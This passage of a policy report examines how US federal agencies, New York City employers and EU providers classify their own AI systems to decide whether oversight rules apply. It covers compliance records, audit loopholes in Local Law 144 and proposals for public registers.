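2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
4. train the staff who use it;
5. arrange human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

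An agency that rents software and can't see the model still has to test it. The agency can send the system queries and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results back.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the current process, its costs, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Assessors must also consider the effects of not using AI, which Article 27 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and notes any gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, and that official can sign even if the reviewer found gaps. The memo doesn't require the agency to publish the assessment.

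There are two exceptions. The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt if the officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check exposed real welfare applicants to investigation, and this exemption might allow a US agency to run a similar pilot without an impact assessment.

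Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices. If a high-impact use of AI doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it. This is a stronger sanction than most fines, but the agency has to impose it on itself. The memo gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system can't rely on the memo in court to get the system switched off.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

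Reporters asked 28 agencies about their progress for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had done the most visible work. It had 90 high-impact uses of AI in operation, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it filled in all nine compliance fields for each in its public inventory. It retired four other uses or moved them back to the stage before launch. The State Department retired one that it had been piloting. The duty to stop therefore seems to have had some effect, though the departments may have had other reasons for these changes.

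The inventories contain the agencies' own answers and don't show how well anyone did the checks. A NASA spokesperson said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory showed that the agency was still developing the monitoring and hadn't completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one high-impact use in operation, which did not yet meet all the requirements. Without a waiver, the EPA should have stopped that use, but it described its compliance work as "underway".

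Some agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from all seven practices. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA did it for a records management system. These changes may well have been corrections, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. But an agency that wanted to avoid the work would have made the same change, so the new classification alone doesn't show why it was made.

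The Department of Energy had also waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It had classed that tool as not high-impact, so the tool needed neither the review nor the waiver. This suggests staff were still unsure how the rules worked.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not replied to FedScoop or posted an updated inventory. They may have done the checks without reporting them. Some of their systems are high-stakes. For example, Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited that department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research body, did not accept this as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for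 a year. Agencies had also been preparing for similar rules from the previous administration since March 2024.

### A fraud pilot that nobody listed

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found in September that the SBA had no process for identifying them. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general focused particularly on a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which the SBA had left out of its inventory. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for what the documents called a fraud prevention pilot.

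SBA managers told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and has the better argument, because the memo lists fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact. But the presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. The managers could reply that a flag only starts an investigation and that a person decides what happens next. The benefits agency could say the same about its ranking, even if a high rank stopped a claimant's payments for months.

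Before the inspector general's review, the SBA's inventory showed no high-impact uses of AI. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying such uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already found in May that the SBA did not consistently follow the reporting rules.

### Does human review make a tool low-impact?

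In August 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, encouraged agencies to classify fewer uses of AI as high-impact, advising them that most uses in hiring, including evaluating applicants, generally don't qualify. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it.

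OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that agencies would not have to test a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them. He argued that such a tool can have a large effect on who gets the job. He said he had seen many agencies use the same logic in their inventories.

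OPM's argument works for the people whose files an official reviews. Suppose a federal agency used the hiring tool from the earlier example, which selected 492 of 1,800 applicants. If officials review only those 492 files, nobody independently reviews the rejection of the other 1,308 people, among them 160 qualified men and 176 qualified women. By OPM's test, the tool's output would then be a principal basis for most of the rejections. Reviewing all 1,800 files at ten minutes each would take 300 hours and remove much of the reason for buying the tool.

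Even officials who read every file may defer to the software, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment often did. Agencies may also lack the staff for careful review. Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" due to cuts. An agency in that position can't justify skipping the tests by saying that its staff review the software's output carefully.

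### New York City's law on hiring tools

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool is covered only if the employer:

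- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other factor; or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer still chooses the auditor, as factories in Gujarat chose theirs before the pollution experiment.

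The law requires only one of the three checks, a narrow system evaluation. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, the training data, or how many qualified people the tool rejects.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if nine of the ten highest scores belong to men and the employer interviews only the top ten, a man's chance of an interview is nine times a woman's.

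The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example of 2,571 applicants, the auditor could omit the 17 Native American women. The tool selected seven of them, for an impact ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. A ratio that unstable is a poor guide, but if every auditor omits the group every year, nobody will learn how such tools treat it.

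The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

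### What a missing audit means

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports an early attempt to measure compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were applying for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs in shops or warehouses.

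These figures suggest widespread non-compliance but don't prove it. An employer without a published audit may be acting lawfully, because it has no automated tool or has one that counts for less than some other factor. Or it may be in breach, because it has never heard of the law, started using a tool before finding an auditor, or hid a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 14 audits would mean full compliance if only 14 of the 267 employers used covered tools, but 28% compliance if 50 did.

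The researchers also asked employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, and another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Auditors have a commercial interest in describing bias as common. But employers have a motive to hide a bad audit, because publishing it would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines.

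### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned matters such as the auditors' independence, their data and the publication of results. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the review could not find employers that had used a tool and published nothing.

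DCWP mostly waited for complaints, but many complaints could not reach it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Rejected applicants also rarely know that a tool scored them, or how much the score counted, so most violations would go unreported even if the hotline worked perfectly.

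DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department lost most test complaints and hardly searched for violations itself. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more thoroughly. Citing limited resources, it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

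Wright and colleagues thought DCWP lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller found that the law allowed it. The comptroller's reading seems more plausible, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation even if no one has complained.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. Such a list would also help DCWP, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to submit one.

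### Three ways out of the rules

US agencies, New York employers and EU providers all make the initial decision about whether the strict rules apply to them. In the EU, the "filter" in Article 6(3) of the AI Act can exempt software that performs narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, improves work a person has already finished, or spots departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement.

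| | US agencies | New York employers | EU providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way out | Output is not a principal basis for a decision | Score is not the only or weightiest factor and does not overrule people | System poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions |
| Written reasons | Required for listed uses | Not required | Required |
| What the public sees | Summary of the reasons | Nothing | Entry in an EU database |
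| Who can disagree | The agency's chief AI officer | DCWP | National regulators |

In 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening the EU's version further by no longer requiring providers that exempt their own systems to register them. Cooley notes that lawmakers rejected this and kept a simplified registration. Even a short entry lets regulators and journalists find out that a system exists, which nobody can do for an exempt tool in New York.

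The hiring tool would face very different requirements in the three places. In the EU it could not use the exemption, because it profiles individuals. A US agency that followed OPM's advice would probably class it as not high-impact. In New York, whether it needs an audit depends on a recruiter's formula. An employer that gives the tool's score 34% of the weight and two other factors 33% each needs an audit. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to another factor, it doesn't need one, although nearly all the same people will get interviews.

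The formula can also be misleading. Suppose the other two factors are the right to work in the US and a minimum qualification, and almost every applicant has both. The score then determines nearly the whole ranking, even though it has only a third of the weight. A better trigger would be based on how often the outcome would change without the score, which an employer could test on past applications.

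Governments are also lenient with themselves. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the state comptroller, after examining New York State's agencies in 2025, objected that the state's AI policy let each agency decide what counted as responsible use. Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025) mentions that one agency in the audit had never tested the accuracy of software that identifies people by voice. Another said it wasn't using AI, apparently because it understood the term more narrowly than the auditors did. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a similar problem in New York City's government, which relied on its agencies to report their own tools and made some risk assessments voluntary.

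### Why let organisations decide?

There are good reasons to let the organisation make the first decision. The same software can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it is used, and the people who use it know which. A score that recruiters glance at after reading a file does less damage than one that rejects people automatically, so it makes sense for the rules to depend on use. A regulator that had to classify every system in advance would need a huge staff, and organisations would wait months for permission to use even simple tools such as spelling checkers.

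Classifying too many systems as high-impact is also a problem. If staff at Oak Ridge had to assess every office assistant as thoroughly as a medical device, they would have less time for systems that could hurt someone. OPM also reminded agencies that they can still use a tool labelled high-impact. This weakens the case for avoiding the label, since the agency would only have to take precautions that it ought to take anyway with a tool that judges job applicants.

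The organisation with the best information about whether a check is required also saves money by deciding that it isn't. It can still make the first decision, as long as someone else can see and overturn it.

### Making the decision visible

Public registers would help if they included the systems that organisations consider exempt, with specific reasons. New York has no central collection of audits or of decisions that no audit was needed. The city could require larger employers to list every automated hiring tool they use and, for each one without an audit, state how much weight its output has. An employer that left its entry blank would then be breaking the rules, and DCWP could investigate false statements. The register would not include systems that their owners leave out, such as the SBA's fraud pilot, so officials would need to compare it with contracts and payments to software suppliers.

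Outsiders could also review the classifications, as Canada's peer reviewers do for systems above the lowest level. In the US, inspectors general could examine a random sample of the uses that agencies have labelled "not high-impact", starting with those on the memo's list. The New York comptroller said he would seek a state law requiring regular independent audits of how agencies govern AI.

The AI Act lets regulators fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements. The US memo sets no penalty for a wrong label, and agencies that missed the April deadline were not fined. Punishing every honest mistake would be unwise, because agencies would then label everything high-impact to be safe. It would be fairer to penalise organisations that kept no record of their reasons or left out facts they knew.

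New York state legislators have proposed going beyond the city's law. One bill would require employers with at least 100 workers to have an impartial auditor assess their hiring tools, according to the New York State Senate. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* describes earlier bills that would have let applicants sue both employers and the developers of the tools. A right to sue would make enforcement less dependent on DCWP's budget. Whether Local Law 144 applies depends on how the employer used the score, and a rejected applicant who sued could ask a court to order the employer to disclose this.
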